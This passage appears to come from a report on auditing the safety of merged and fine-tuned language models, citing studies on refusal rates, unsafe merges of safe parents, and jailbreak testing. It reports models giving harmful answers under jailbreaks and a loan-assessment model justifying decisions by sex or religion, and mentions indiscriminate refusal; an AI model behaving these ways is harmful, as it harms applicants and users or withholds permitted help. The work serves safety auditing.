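Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, fine-tuned four instruct models on harmless data and found that 15 of the 16 resulting models refused less often than the originals. Adding a safety task vector raised the average refusal rate of a Llama-3.1-8B model fine-tuned on mathematics from 77.5% to 96.7%, above its instruct model's 80.3%. It raised the rate of a Llama-3.2-3B model fine-tuned on code from 13.6% to 68.0%, short of its instruct model's 78.1%. Seth and colleagues caution that a model with a higher refusal rate isn't always safer, because it may be refusing indiscriminately.

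If one parent has lost its safety, a merged model can inherit safety from the other, so merging is another way for a lost property to return.

### A loss that is on no branch

*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that two parents can each pass safety tests and still produce an unsafe merge. The paper's comparison merges, made from ordinary models, were about as safe as their parents. For example, two Llama-3 derivatives gave harmful answers to 1.0% and 1.9% of requests, and their merge to 3.1%. Three such merges are too few to estimate how often ordinary parents produce an unsafe one.

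Conversely, a parent's fault may not reach the merged model. *DiffSafeMerge* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied merged image models with a hidden fault in one or both parents. The fault disappeared in 10 of 14 equal merges.

In a tree, if a safe parent has an unsafe child, safety must have been lost on the branch that joins them. If a merged model is unsafe but both its parents are safe, the loss may come from combining those particular parents, in those proportions and by that method, rather than from either parent's line. The auditor should then record the loss at the merge itself.

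If safe parents produce an unsafe merged model, their other descendants may still be safe, so the auditor should look specifically for other merges of the same parents. Two developers who merge the same pair may each produce an unsafe model. Neither model inherited the loss of safety from the other or from a parent, but both losses have the same cause.

Merging takes little compute, so an auditor who has the parents and the recipe can repeat it. If the rebuilt merge is safe and the published one is not, the developer probably fine-tuned the model after merging, and it became unsafe at that stage. If the rebuilt merge is also unsafe, the auditor can change the proportions of the parents or replace one parent with the base or instruct model that both came from. Cancer researchers can't rerun a patient's tumour with one mutation left out.

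Sometimes the experiment does not identify one parent as the cause. In the two-weight example, replacing either parent with a copy of the other returns the output to 0, so neither parent alone caused the 1.

### What an auditor should test

The auditor should test the merged model itself, in the version people download, and use more than one test. Seth and colleagues found that a medical fine-tune of Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of the harmful requests in one standard collection and 22.1% in another. An auditor who used only one collection would have reached a very different conclusion depending on which one it was.

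Some of the tests should match the model's intended use. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model to assess loan applications, and its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But on prompts about fair lending, the share of answers that justified decisions by traits such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. Repairing the weights raised the general refusal rate to 93.5%, above the original level, yet 91.7% of the lending answers still justified decisions by such traits.

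Testing with a fixed list of requests is not enough either, because real attackers adapt. Ma and colleagues' Gemma-2-9B merge gave harmful answers to 2% of fixed requests, but to 60% when the researchers tried several known jailbreaks on each. The unmerged Gemma model failed on 64% under the same attack, so the weakness came from the parent. The parent's result under attack was a good guide to the merge's, but its refusals of plain requests would have been badly misleading, so parents are worth testing under attack too.

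The auditor should also check that the merge still answers harmless requests, and separately test any other safety ability it is supposed to have, such as grading harm. If there are too many merges to test at once, the auditor should start with those that have an uncensored model or a base model as a parent. Merges of two safe models can be tested later, but each still needs its own test.
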